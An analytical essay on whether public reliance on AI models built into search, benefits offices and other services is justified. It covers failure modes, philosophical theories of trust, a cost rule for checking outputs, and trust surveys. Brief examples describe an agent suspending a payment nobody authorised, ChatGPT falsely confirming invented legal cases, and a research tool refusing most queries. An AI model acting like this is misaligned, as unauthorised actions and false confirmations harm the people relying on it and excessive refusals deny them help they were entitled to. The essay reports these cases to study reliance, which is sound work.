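# Public Trust in AI Models as Infrastructure: Is Reliance Justified by Their Record?

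## Trust, reliance and AI models as infrastructure

Large AI models are now built into search engines, phones, office software and public services, and many people act on what the models produce. Surveys and usage records largely show how much people rely on these models. How much people should rely on them is a separate question that depends on how often the models fail, in what ways, and who suffers the consequences. A product can gain millions of users before anyone outside the company has measured its error rate, and a system with an excellent record can go unused because nobody trusts it. Both questions matter most in essential services, meaning those whose failure quickly harms many people, such as health care, benefits, courts, payments and power.

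### Foundation models and their routes to the public

Most of these products run on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that many different products and services reuse as a component. ChatGPT, for example, is one product that runs on the foundation model GPT. *Fragile Foundations* (Washington, 2025), a report for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, takes its definition from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which adds that these models are generally trained by self-supervision and can be adapted to new jobs. In self-supervision, the model learns by predicting one piece of a text from the rest of it, across an enormous collection, so nobody has to mark each example right or wrong. A company can then adapt the finished model, for instance by fine-tuning, a much smaller round of training on examples of the new job.

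AI models are most visible in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, where users know that a machine is answering and have chosen to use it. In a search engine, the user types a query as before, and a generated summary appears along with the links without being requested. Models are least visible inside other organisations' software. A bank, a hospital or a ministry buys a program that passes part of its work to a model, and the institution puts its own name on the result.

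Suppose a claimant asks on a benefits office's website whether she would lose her housing support if she took a part-time job. The office's software adds text she never sees, such as instructions about tone and scope and perhaps extracts from the current regulations, and sends it with her question to a data centre run by the model's developer or a cloud company. The model generates a reply, which the office's software may screen before the claimant reads it under the office's letterhead. The office, its software supplier and the developer all helped shape that reply, but she knows only of the office's involvement.

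In November 2026 Meta and OpenAI launched personal assistants called Muse and Dots. Press Gazette's *Publishers need to fight back following launch of Muse and Dots*, a comment piece written from the publishers' side, describes them as always on and able to monitor whatever the user connects, such as an inbox, a diary, social media accounts or a bank account. A user can ask once for a daily news briefing and keep receiving it. The author considers these assistants to be at the early-adopter stage but expects that to change.

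The fullest recent measure of how many people use or encounter generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other material on request) is the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). The polling firm YouGov questioned 18,921 people in nine countries between 14 August and 28 September 2026, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias*. In the six countries with earlier figures, 51% now use generative AI every week, compared with 34% in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) and 18% the year before that. Daily use rose from 7% in 2024 to 16% in 2025 and 28% in 2026. Across the nine countries, seven in ten respondents had encountered AI in the past week in services they already used. Of all respondents, 57% had encountered it in search engines, 25% on phones, tablets or computers, and 21% in social media and messaging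 apps. Agents, which carry out tasks with little human intervention, remain uncommon. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 14% had used one for a real task in the past week and that 67% had not used one at all. Weekly use of generative AI ranges from 68% in Argentina to 42% in the United Kingdom, according to C5N's *Argentina lidera el uso semanal de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), which cautions that an online survey mostly represents people who are online, and this raises the figures. However, respondents can report only the AI they noticed, which lowers the figures by leaving out models used in places such as a bank's back office or a ministry's letter-writing software.

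### What makes something infrastructure

Many services depend on infrastructure such as a water main or a payment network. The people who use those services rarely choose or inspect that infrastructure, and most do not think about it until it breaks. The Reuters Institute now applies the word "infrastructure" to AI in its report's subtitle, and Washington directly compares the two, saying that foundation models run in the background with little intervention, as most infrastructure does.

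AI models already fit the description of infrastructure well in search. When a single company puts generated answers on its results page, it changes what a very large public reads, and none of those readers had to sign up. Elsewhere, people still choose to use AI. ECO puts ChatGPT's weekly reach in the six countries at 34%, and those users went to it by name. Across the nine countries, one respondent in ten pays for an AI system. But even users who choose carefully cannot inspect the system they use. Companies refuse to disclose their training material, as Washington notes, which makes it harder for authors who sue over copyright to prove that a model contains their work.

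The comparison with infrastructure is weaker when it comes to failures, because those of AI models are harder to notice. When the power fails, everyone knows because the lights go out, but a model that has gone wrong usually goes on producing fluent sentences. Washington recounts a case from May 2024 in which Google's AI search suggested cooking pizza with glue, which a journalist traced to a single Reddit post more than ten years old. Readers caught that error because it was absurd. If a model gave a claimant an equally baseless figure for how much she may earn before losing her housing support, it would look like any other figure, and she might learn of the error months later, when the office asks for its money back.

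AI models also lack a unit of quality. An electricity company must keep its supply within a stated voltage range, and anyone with a meter can check. No comparable instrument measures whether advice about housing support is correct. Public oversight is weaker too. Washington wrote that foundation models, unlike most infrastructure, face neither disclosure mandates nor regulatory oversight. That claim was sweeping and is now dated, because she published in September 2025, before the European Union began to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, and drew on interviews from late 2024. Still, nothing in those rules resembles a water company's duty to maintain supply.

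Most people could also still do without AI models. Nearly half of respondents in the six countries do not use generative AI in a given week, and a claimant whose office's chatbot fails may be able to phone instead. How long that stays true depends on what happens to the alternatives. ECO reports that among people who use generative AI, the share who now use search engines less exceeds the share who use them more by 13 percentage points. For news websites, the gap is 3 points. Personal assistants are also hard to leave because they collect information about their users' habits, money and friendships, and Press Gazette points out that anyone who switches to a rival must build this up again.

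So the same AI model can be infrastructure in one place and an optional convenience in another, even on the same day. For the benefits office, whether the model is infrastructure depends on whether the office kept its telephone staff and whether they still know the rules.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance means acting on a system's output, or letting the system act, without redoing the work oneself. The claimant relies on the model when she takes the part-time job because she read in its reply that her housing support was safe. A caseworker relies on it when he sends a letter it drafted after only glancing at the text. If he looks up the regulation and works out the answer himself before sending the letter, he has used the model without relying on it for the answer. The ministry relies on the model on a far larger scale when it closes the telephone line because the chatbot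 handles most questions.

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to rely on someone or something while exposed to harm if it fails. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can be trusted or only the people behind it, but researchers can still ask about the attitude in surveys. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of those who run it, that make relying on it reasonable. For the benefits office, these include the model's error rate on the questions claimants actually ask, a supply of up-to-date regulations, a person who can correct mistakes, and a developer who gives notice before changing the model. A claimant's confidence or suspicion does not change how trustworthy the system is.

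People often rely on a model without trusting it. The claimant may think the chatbot is poor and still follow its advice because the form is due tomorrow and the telephone queue is two hours long. She may not know that a model wrote the letter she received, and so depend on the model without having any attitude towards it. Or someone else may have decided that she would rely on a model, as the ministry did when it closed the telephone line.

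Convenience is a large part of why people use AI, even when they choose freely. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 64% gave a faster and easier answer as a main reason for using it and 56% the ease of a back-and-forth in ordinary language, while 21% said that they got more reliable information from it than from other sources. Simon, one of the report's three authors, concludes that trust is not central to why people use these systems at this stage. Most of those who use AI for information also say that they trust the answers, so his conclusion about motives is not evidence of mass distrust, but it does mean that a rise in use cannot be treated as a sign of trust. *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo* (Santamato, 2026) lists researching a topic (24%) and asking for advice (20%) as the most common uses, and a bad answer has consequences in both.

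Whether reliance is wise depends on the kind of question being asked, and an average can hide that. Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 questions a week. Of these, 900 concern payment dates and forms, and the model gets 2% of them wrong. The other 100 concern part-time earnings, where the rules are intricate, and the model gets 30% of them wrong. That makes 18 errors in the first group and 30 in the second, or 48 in all. The office can therefore truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95.2%, even though a claimant who asks about part-time earnings has a 30% chance of getting a wrong answer.

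Suppose the office can check 100 replies a week and its checkers spot every error. Checking 100 replies at random would catch about five errors, while checking the 100 replies about earnings would catch 30. An office that checks the earnings replies practises calibrated reliance: it relies on the system more when the system is more likely to be right. To do this, it needs to know where the model is weak, which the average error rate doesn't show. An office that sends out the earnings replies unread shows over-reliance, which means accepting output that it should have rejected or checked. Under-reliance, which means rejecting output that would have helped, also does harm but rarely makes the news. For example, a caseworker might discard a correct letter about payment dates and make the claimant wait a week for his own version.

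Reliance is warranted when the person or institution has adequate grounds for it, whether or not the output turns out to be right. A caseworker who sends a routine reply after months of spot checks has good grounds, even if that reply is one of the 18 bad ones. His colleague who approves a reply about earnings without checking it lacks such grounds, even if the reply happens to be correct.

### Five ways to fail

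The most familiar failure is a wrong answer. When a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact, this is usually called hallucination, a term Washington dislikes because it makes a systematic error sound mysterious. She describes one cause that is directly relevant to a benefits office. An older version of a law is often far more common in the training data than its recent replacement, so someone who asks about unemployment policy may receive the old rule. Developers also tend to leave a model unchanged until the next version is ready, even as laws change. An office can reduce the problem by supplying the current regulations with every question, but it must keep them up to date, and the model may still not follow them.

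Inconsistency is a different fault. The claimant asks the same question on Monday and Thursday, or her neighbour asks it in other words, and the replies conflict although nothing relevant has changed. At least one reply may be correct, but that doesn't help the person who received the other. Replies can also differ by characteristics that ought not to matter, such as gender. In her preface to Washington's report, Teresa Staiger of the Bertelsmann Stiftung cites a chatbot from Austria's employment agency that steered women towards cooking or nursing and men towards IT. Each piece of that advice may not look wrong on its own, so the fault shows only when someone compares the replies given to men and women.

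A model that can act as well as write can take an action nobody authorised. For example, if the office lets it update claimants' records and a caseworker asks it to draft a letter about a missing document, it might write an accurate letter but also suspend the payment. It can be hard to establish who has authority, because more than one party may have a right to refuse. Press Gazette's writer needed only one prompt to set up a service on Dots that collects the homepages of the BBC and the Telegraph every day, although both sites block OpenAI's automated visitors. The publishers had not agreed to this, even though the user had. The companies' defence is that a human started the process.

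An outage or withdrawal leaves the office with no answer at all. The data centre may go down for an afternoon, the developer may retire the version on which the office built its service, or a court may order the product off the market. However accurate the system was, the damage depends on the fallback, which is how a service keeps running when the AI system is wrong, unavailable or withdrawn. An office with trained telephone staff can keep working with some disruption, but one that let them go two years ago will have a queue of people who cannot pay their rent.

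The last problem is the same error repeated across many services. A careful claimant might ask the benefits office, a charity and her bank the same question. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will mislead her about once in 8,000 cases (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If all three use software that runs on the same model, and it makes the same errors in each service, they will all mislead her once in 20 cases, and their agreement will make her more confident in the wrong answer. Real services fall somewhere between these two cases because each adds its own instructions and documents. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several services fail at once because they share a component, supplier or weakness.

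One event can fall under several of these headings. For example, a developer replaces a model overnight with a newer version that is better on average. The next morning, the benefits office gives a new answer about part-time earnings. That answer is wrong, and so is the answer at every other office that uses the model.

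## Arguments about when reliance is justified

Any office that answers questions about benefits will sometimes give a wrong answer, whether a model or a caseworker writes the replies. An occasional failure is therefore not enough to show that people should stop relying on a system. Philosophers disagree about what would be enough. Some look at the system itself, particularly its purpose or error rate. Others look at how much a user can find out about an answer, or at the organisations responsible for it. In practice, the office also has to decide for each reply whether the harm that checking would prevent justifies the effort.

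### Trust between people and reliance on machines

People can rely on a person or a model without trust. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) argued that trust is reliance on another person's good will, whereas plain reliance can rest on that person's habits, fears or interests. For example, if somebody has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may have to keep buying there and may rely on the poisoner's fear of new security guards. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them. Because trust also gives the other person an opportunity to do harm, Baier held that it is reasonable only with good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, or at least without good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference.

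In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) rejected a European Commission expert group's proposal that people should trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations around it, on the grounds that an AI model has no good will. In his analysis, someone who trusts another person to do something is confident that it will happen, believes the other person is competent, and is vulnerable if it doesn't happen. These conditions can also hold when someone relies on an AI system. But someone who trusts also expects the other to act out of good will or commitment, and can feel betrayed, whereas passengers are only disappointed when a lift breaks down. Some philosophers leave out these further conditions and define trust as a prediction from past behaviour, which Ryan considers to be reliance. He cites Nancy Potter's example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal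 sanctions, so they can rely on him without trusting him. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* applies the same distinction to medicine.

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, object that definitions of this kind depend too heavily on human psychology. A self-driving car can be trustworthy or untrustworthy even though it has no good will. The philosopher Thi Nguyen offers a definition that suits objects better. He holds that to trust something is to stop questioning it, as a climber does when she forgets about the rope and concentrates on her next move. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, accept that people could take this attitude towards a machine, but they think encouraging it would be dangerous, because nobody who deploys or regulates an AI system has a right to ignore what it does.

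Ryan grants that people can say they trust a machine, but he considers that trust misplaced, and also harmful because it draws attention away from the people who should answer for the machine. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, the manufacturer cannot excuse itself by saying the car decided on its own. His point about responsibility holds under any definition of trust, since a claimant who loses money by following a chatbot's advice can seek redress only from people and organisations. But knowing who is responsible does not help her decide whether to follow the advice. Kant's neighbours were right to tell the time by him because his habits were regular, and a benefits office needs a comparable reason to rely on its chatbot.

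### Obligations that come with a function

Governments and companies have published many lists of the qualities that make AI trustworthy, such as safety, fairness and explainability. Simion and Kelp complain that these lists don't explain why a quality belongs on them. They propose one underlying idea, that something is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to fulfil its obligations. On their account, a person or system is maximally trustworthy for a task if its disposition to fulfil its obligation to do that task is as strong as it could be. The closer it comes to that maximum, the more trustworthy it is. We can correctly call it simply "trustworthy" when it comes close enough on the tasks that matter. Which tasks matter and how close is close enough depend on the context. For example, a doctor's patients may care about different tasks from the hospital's stakeholders.

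A machine can have obligations in this sense because it has a function, and no promise is required. A heart malfunctions when it fails to beat at a normal rate, and a washing machine can malfunction too. If a benefits chatbot's function is to tell claimants the current rules, then safety and transparency belong on the list because they help it do so. The word "disposed" matters because a chatbot can have a perfect record and still be disposed to fail. It might have answered 1,000 questions correctly only because none of them concerned part-time earnings, and still be disposed to fail the next claimant who asks about them.

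But functions can be badly chosen. Simion and Kelp raise a version of this problem against the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who defined trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. If a machine's commitments came from its design, a cancer-diagnosis system whose designers had left out the simplest tumours would count as trustworthy, because it would do everything its design required. Simion and Kelp's own theory faces a related difficulty with foundation models, which have no single function. The developer may have built the model as a general assistant, the supplier may have adapted it to cut staff costs, and the office may have bought it to inform claimants. The model could then cut costs well but serve claimants badly.

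A thing can acquire a function through a history of success, as the heart did by pumping blood in our ancestors, as well as from its designer's intentions. On this view, if offices have kept a chatbot because it informs claimants correctly, informing them correctly is part of its function, whatever the supplier had in mind. This doesn't help much with a use that began last month, because it has little history. Alternatively, a system's obligations could come from the role it fills. A chatbot that answers in place of a caseworker would then have the caseworker's obligations, including a duty to warn claimants when a case is unusual. An office can adopt that standard on the first day, but the office still needs evidence that the chatbot meets it.

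### Reliable processes

Reliabilism, a theory in the philosophy of knowledge, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain how the process works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a version called computational reliabilism for computer simulations, which are often too complex for anyone to follow step by step. They argue that scientists can still be justified in believing a simulation's results if they have good evidence that the method is reliable. The same reasoning is attractive for large AI models because nobody can fully trace how one produces a sentence.

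Rathkopf and Heinrichs illustrate reliabilism with a disagreement over whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. An oncologist who gets 950 out of 1,000 such judgments right considers her eligible, while an AI system that gets 990 right classifies her as ineligible. A strict reliabilist would conclude that the system's judgment is better justified, because only error rates count.

Andrea Ferrario applies reliabilism to people's assessments of a system. According to the summary in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026), a user's degree of confidence in a system is justified when it results from a reliable method of assessment, meaning one that tends to make perceived trustworthiness match actual trustworthiness. Suppose the benefits office is confident in its chatbot because it has read the supplier's brochure. That confidence is unjustified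 even if the chatbot is excellent, because suppliers praise good and bad products alike in their brochures. Six months of careful spot checks could justify the same degree of confidence.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs reject the strict reliabilist's conclusion about the oncologist because an error rate leaves out what the errors are like. In a well-known experiment, researchers altered a photograph of a panda almost imperceptibly, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error "strange" if it results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and if anyone who knew the truth would find it wildly wrong. Strange errors also occur without deliberate tampering. The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagines a man called Roger who identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus.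 After hearing that, most people would trust his other answers less, whatever his score.

A reliabilist can respond by considering how much damage errors do as well as how many there are. The oncologist makes 50 errors in 1,000 judgments and the system makes 10, so the system does less harm unless its average error is more than five times as damaging. But the damage from errors that nobody can foresee is hard to estimate. Humphreys suggests accepting only models whose answers are always within a set distance of the truth. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that testing could ever show that a model meets this limit, and they point out that the limit might lead hospitals to discard accurate models for less accurate ones whose mistakes look more familiar. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, so someone would have to measure how often a language model makes strange errors about housing support.

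Reliabilism also has an older difficulty, the generality problem, because any one answer can be attributed to many processes at once. A claimant who asks the benefits office's chatbot about part-time earnings can correctly describe the process behind her answer as 95.2% reliable, counting all questions, or 70% reliable, counting only questions like hers. She should use the narrowest category for which the office has enough data, though even that may be too broad if she has two part-time jobs.

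### Warnings, inspection and the right to challenge

A claimant does not usually see the office's test results, and a wrong answer looks much like a right one. Karnatak and colleagues therefore argue that accuracy is necessary but not enough to justify reliance. They set three conditions for a particular user to have adequate grounds to rely on a particular output.

The condition that Karnatak and colleagues call epistemic humility requires a system to make the limits of its competence clear while the user is deciding whether to rely on it. A general disclaimer does not meet this condition, because the warning must tell the user what to do, and the system must keep to it when she asks again. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it replied that they were.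 Karnatak and colleagues count two failures, the missing warning in the first answer and the false confirmation in the second. A developer who tested only first answers would have missed the false confirmation. Karnatak and colleagues do not excuse the lawyers, who still had a duty to check.

Epistemic access requires that users can inspect the basis of an output and challenge it. Links to sources are not enough. Karnatak and colleagues draw on a test by Magesh and colleagues of three commercial legal research tools, which hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of those responses cited a real case that did not support the point. A lawyer can find an invented case by searching for it, but to catch a misused one she has to read it, work out which parts are binding and compare it with what the tool wrote. The test didn't examine whether lawyers could see why a tool had chosen its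 sources or could correct its answers, so it covers only part of epistemic access.

To resist epistemic injustice, a system must take people's knowledge and needs seriously regardless of who they are. In one audit that Karnatak and colleagues cite, Wilson and Caliskan changed only the names on résumés, and the three models they tested favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of racial comparisons. IatroBench, a medical benchmark, presented the same clinical facts either as a patient's question or as a consultation by a physician, and the models gave the supposed physician more complete guidance. In its leading example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a medication dose, while a patient with the same problem received only a general referral.

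A system has to satisfy all three conditions. A benefits chatbot might explain its uncertainty and cite every regulation, yet still fail because it gives fuller answers to people who write like officials. A combined trust score could hide that failure, so Karnatak and colleagues want evaluators to report on each condition separately.

Their conditions may seem too demanding. Patients take licensed medicines without being able to usefully inspect the trial data, and few people would call them reckless. If a claimant knew that independent testers had found a chatbot erred once in 10,000 replies about housing support, the claimant would seem to have good grounds for relying on it, even if it cited no sources. Karnatak and colleagues can answer that their conditions apply only where outputs shape people's beliefs and reasoning, and that how much they require depends on the stakes. They also allow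 substitutes, such as audits, summaries of evidence or a route for appeals, where a company cannot disclose how a system works. Allowing these substitutes makes their position more plausible but also brings it closer to reliabilism, because an audit helps the claimant only if the auditors' methods are reliable.

Warnings can also be unhelpful when they appear too often. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a research tool for policy professionals. When it had only about 50 reports to draw on, it declined to answer 40% to 70% of the time, and users concluded that it was not very capable. With more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users could then read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was lacking. Similarly, if the benefits office's chatbot flagged every reply, claimants could not use the flags to decide which ones to check. Karnatak and colleagues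 recommend making outputs harder to accept as the risk of relying on them rises. They offer principles but no validated measuring instrument, so the office would have to test whether its warnings change what claimants do.

### The institutions behind the system

An airline passenger usually knows nothing about the pilot. She trusts the airline, which is subject to laws and inspections, to employ well-trained and well-rested pilots. In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) calls this social trust and distinguishes it from interpersonal trust, which depends on morals and reputation. He expects people to confuse the two when they deal with AI, because a system that talks like a person seems like a friend, although it is a service that a company runs for profit. If a chatbot recommends a hotel, the user cannot tell whether the hotel is the best deal or paid the company for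 the recommendation.

Schneier concludes that governments should regulate the organisations that build and control AI, and suggests giving them duties like those of doctors and lawyers, who must act in their clients' interests. At the time, he criticised lawmakers for trying to regulate the systems instead of the people behind them. That criticism doesn't apply to the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and places its duties on the organisations that supply and use AI systems. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) still saw companies marketing AI as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for its failures.

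Trust in an institution can be misplaced too. Ryan quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that deceivers can attract trust and trustworthy people can fail to win it. O'Neill has long argued that institutions should aim to be trustworthy, not simply to increase trust. A friendlier greeting from the benefits office's chatbot might lead more claimants to believe its answers without making those answers any better. If the office publishes the chatbot's error rate and repays the people it misled, claimants have a reason to rely on the office, even if surveys show no change in trust.

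An honest, well-run office can still buy a poor model. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that trusting the organisations that manage a technology is different from trusting the technology, just as trusting a prison system is different from trusting a prisoner. It can also be hard to say which organisation is responsible when a developer, a supplier and an office all shaped the reply, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that nobody can be blamed for failing to foresee a particular strange error. Ryan would still hold the companies responsible, as with any other product. But Rathkopf and Heinrichs also argue that anyone who knows a system is prone to strange errors must take account of this and tell the people affected, and they recommend compensation that does not depend on finding someone to blame.

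Song's *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) requires both that the technology be reliable and that the people and organisations involved be trustworthy. Both are needed in the benefits office, because a reliable model reduces the number of claimants who receive wrong advice, and a trustworthy office finds and corrects the remaining errors.

### Comparing a system with its alternatives

Since every alternative fails sometimes, an office should compare the chatbot with whatever would replace it. In the earlier example, the chatbot makes 48 errors a week, 18 on the 900 routine questions and 30 on the 100 about part-time earnings. Suppose the office's staff alone would make 70, 50 on the routine questions and 20 on the earnings questions. If a mistake on a routine question costs €50 and one on an earnings question costs €500, the chatbot's errors cost €15,900 a week and the staff's cost €12,500,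 even though the chatbot makes fewer. The office would do best to give the routine questions to the chatbot and the earnings questions to the staff, cutting the cost to €10,900.

A full comparison would include salaries, suppliers' fees and the cost of waiting. If staff took so long over earnings questions that each of the 100 claimants lost €60, the delay would cost €6,000 a week. That exceeds the €5,000 the office saves by giving those questions to staff, so the chatbot would be the better choice for earnings questions too. Sometimes the only alternative to AI is no help at all. The IatroBench scenarios involve patients who could not use the usual referrals or had already tried them without success. For these patients, a cautious refusal could be worse than an imperfect answer.

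The argument requires accurate figures for the alternative, which an office that has never audited its staff's letters does not have. The alternative can also get worse once the office relies on the chatbot, because staff who no longer answer questions about earnings may forget the rules. Even if the chatbot is the best available option, the office may still need to check some of its replies.

### When an output is worth checking

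Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, take a rule for this from decision theory: check an output before using it when acting on it directly would cost more, on average, than checking it first. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and k the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check, the office pays k and still suffers the errors that the check misses, so the expected cost is k + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper choice when

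p × d × L > k.

Suppose 2% of a certain kind of letter contain an error, a caseworker would catch 80% of those errors, each error costs €500 and each check costs €5. A check then saves 0.02 × 0.8 × €500 = €8 on average, which is more than it costs, so it is worth making. If a better model reduces the error rate to 0.5%, a check saves only €2 and is no longer worth making. The break-even error rate is 1.25%. An office that doesn't know its exact error rate therefore only needs to decide whether the rate is likely to be above or below that figure.

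The quality of the check matters as much as the error rate. Samani and Atkeson discuss an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks, 45 of which were invalid. It caught only 7 of the invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. Here p is 45% but d is only about 16%. If each check cost €5, the 100 checks would cost €500 and prevent seven errors. They would pay off only if each error cost more than about €71, even ignoring the valid plan wrongly rejected. A checking program that caught every invalid plan at the same price would pay off once an error cost more than about €11. Human checkers also miss errors, so an office should measure how many they catch rather than assume a figure such as 80%.

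### Weak points of the rule

To apply the rule, the office needs the chance of error in the case at hand, but it usually knows only how often the model failed on earlier questions or in tests. An average over those questions can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose every error costs €100. At the chatbot's average error rate of 4.8%, a check saves €3.84, which is less than it costs, so the office would check nothing. But a check on a reply about part-time earnings saves €24, and the office loses €1,900 a week, after allowing for the cost of checking, if it skips all 100 of those checks. Samani and Atkeson warn that an estimate holds only for the model and the kinds of input that produced it, and can become outdated when a developer updates the model.

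Some systems try to detect doubtful cases as they arise. Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A language model proposes several actions and scores each one, and the robot keeps those that score above a threshold. The developers set the threshold using earlier instructions whose right action they knew, so that the remaining actions include the right one with a chosen probability. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user. A benefits office could similarly send a question to a caseworker when more than one answer remained plausible. But the guarantee holds across many cases like the earlier ones, and does not apply to a claimant whose circumstances are new.

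An office that follows the rule strictly may also stop checking letters because only 0.5% contain errors, and it will then have no way of telling when the rate rises to 5%. Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend continuing to check a random sample. Each check can be worthwhile even if it costs more than it saves on that letter, because it keeps the estimate of p up to date.

The rule does not specify whose losses count. The office pays for the check, but the claimant bears most of the loss from a mistake. If the office counts only the €50 it spends on correcting a mistake, a check at a 2% error rate saves it 80 cents and seems wasteful. If it also counts the claimant's loss, for a total of €500, the same check saves €8. Ryan notes that people can be vulnerable to AI even if they never chose to delegate anything to it, and Schneier notes that people sometimes have to entrust themselves to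 an organisation because they have no alternative. A claimant whose benefits office has closed its telephone line is in that position. An average also does not show who is harmed. If most of the errors affect people who write in a second language, the office may be treating those claimants unfairly, and a low total cost does not justify that.

Finally, errors may not be independent. If one model checks another, both may have learned the same outdated regulation. Suppose the second model catches 80% of errors in general but only 20% of those the first model makes. The saving in the example then falls from €8 to €2, and the check is no longer worth its cost. Samani and Atkeson cite a study of molecule design in which every language model tested underestimated the same quantity, so weighting some models more than others could not remove the error. To find shared errors, someone has to compare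 the models' answers with a separate standard.

Errors can also be linked across replies. An error rate of 2% might mean 20 wrong letters every week, or none for 49 weeks and then 1,000 in a single week after a faulty update. The average is the same, but an office that can correct 20 letters in a week may not be able to correct 1,000. The problem grows if other offices use the same model. Linked errors can also make checks more valuable. If each mistake found by a check would otherwise reach 50 claimants, a check saves €100 on average even at an error rate of 0.5%, provided the office corrects all 50 letters.

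For errors that matter even when they are rare, Samani and Atkeson recommend a safeguard that does not depend on the model's reliability. The benefits office could have its payment software block any suspension that a caseworker has not approved. Advice is harder to safeguard this way because a person or another model has to judge whether each sentence is correct.

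## Surveys of public trust

People who claim benefits rarely see the results of a benefits office's checks on its chatbot, so they have to base their trust in it on other things, such as their own experience or what they have heard. Pollsters have repeatedly asked the public about such trust in the past few years, most often in the United States.

Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 randomly selected US adults between 19 and 23 March 2026 and asked how much of the time they could trust the information that AI generates. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 3% answered almost all of the time, 18% most of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever. Of those polled, 51% had used AI to research a topic they were curious about, and 20% had used it for medical advice.

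The figure usually quoted is 21%, the sum of the first two answers. "Only some of the time" may be the most sensible answer, although the 21% figure makes people who chose it look distrustful. A claimant who believes the chatbot about payment dates but checks what it tells her about part-time earnings trusts it only some of the time, and her reliance is well calibrated. The share giving one of the first two answers differs little by education, at 22% among people with a four-year college degree and 19% among those without. But only 19% of the graduates said they could hardly ever trust AI, compared with 32% of the others.

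### Use and trust over time

Quinnipiac had asked the same questions in April 2025. Quinnipiac University (2026) reports that over the next eleven months the share using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, while the share trusting its information most or almost all of the time went from 22% to 21%. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes trust as flat, despite its headline. Sampling error alone could move the figure by about 4 points between two polls of this size, so a 1-point change is too small to show that trust fell. Opinions about AI's effects did get worse, with the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rising from 44% to 55%, partly because fewer people had no opinion.

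*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found a similar rise in use. It reported that 49% used chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them every day. The real growth was probably larger, because the 2024 survey asked instead whether people had ever used a chatbot, which would include anyone who had tried one once and given up. Over the next 20 years, 40% expected AI to affect society negatively and 16% positively. Yet 28% of all adults, equivalent to more than half of chatbot users, said that chatbots helped them stay informed, and only 5% said the opposite.

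Young adults are more familiar with AI than older adults, but not more trusting of it. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT, but 48% of those under 30 expect AI to harm society, a higher share than in any older group. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most of all among the young.

Opinion has changed little since the spring, even though AI agents attacked outside companies over the summer. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation. In that survey, 64% said AI is developing too quickly. Pew's figure in February was 63%.

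### Differences between countries

Trust in AI has risen in some countries. In October 2025, the public relations firm Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries. It asked them to rate their trust in AI on a nine-point scale and counted the top four points as trust. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports trust levels of 87% in China, 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in the United Kingdom and 32% in the United States. Since November 2023, trust had risen by 14 points in Brazil, 10 in the United Kingdom, 9 in China and 6 in Germany. The 2-point rise in the United States was too small to distinguish from chance.

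The ranking of the countries is more reliable than the exact figures. Edelman's numbers imply that 78% of Chinese respondents trusted AI in November 2023, but its *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) gives 72%, and the October poll gives 87%. Swings that large are hard to explain by sampling error of about 3 points. The American figure was 32% in both 2025 publications.

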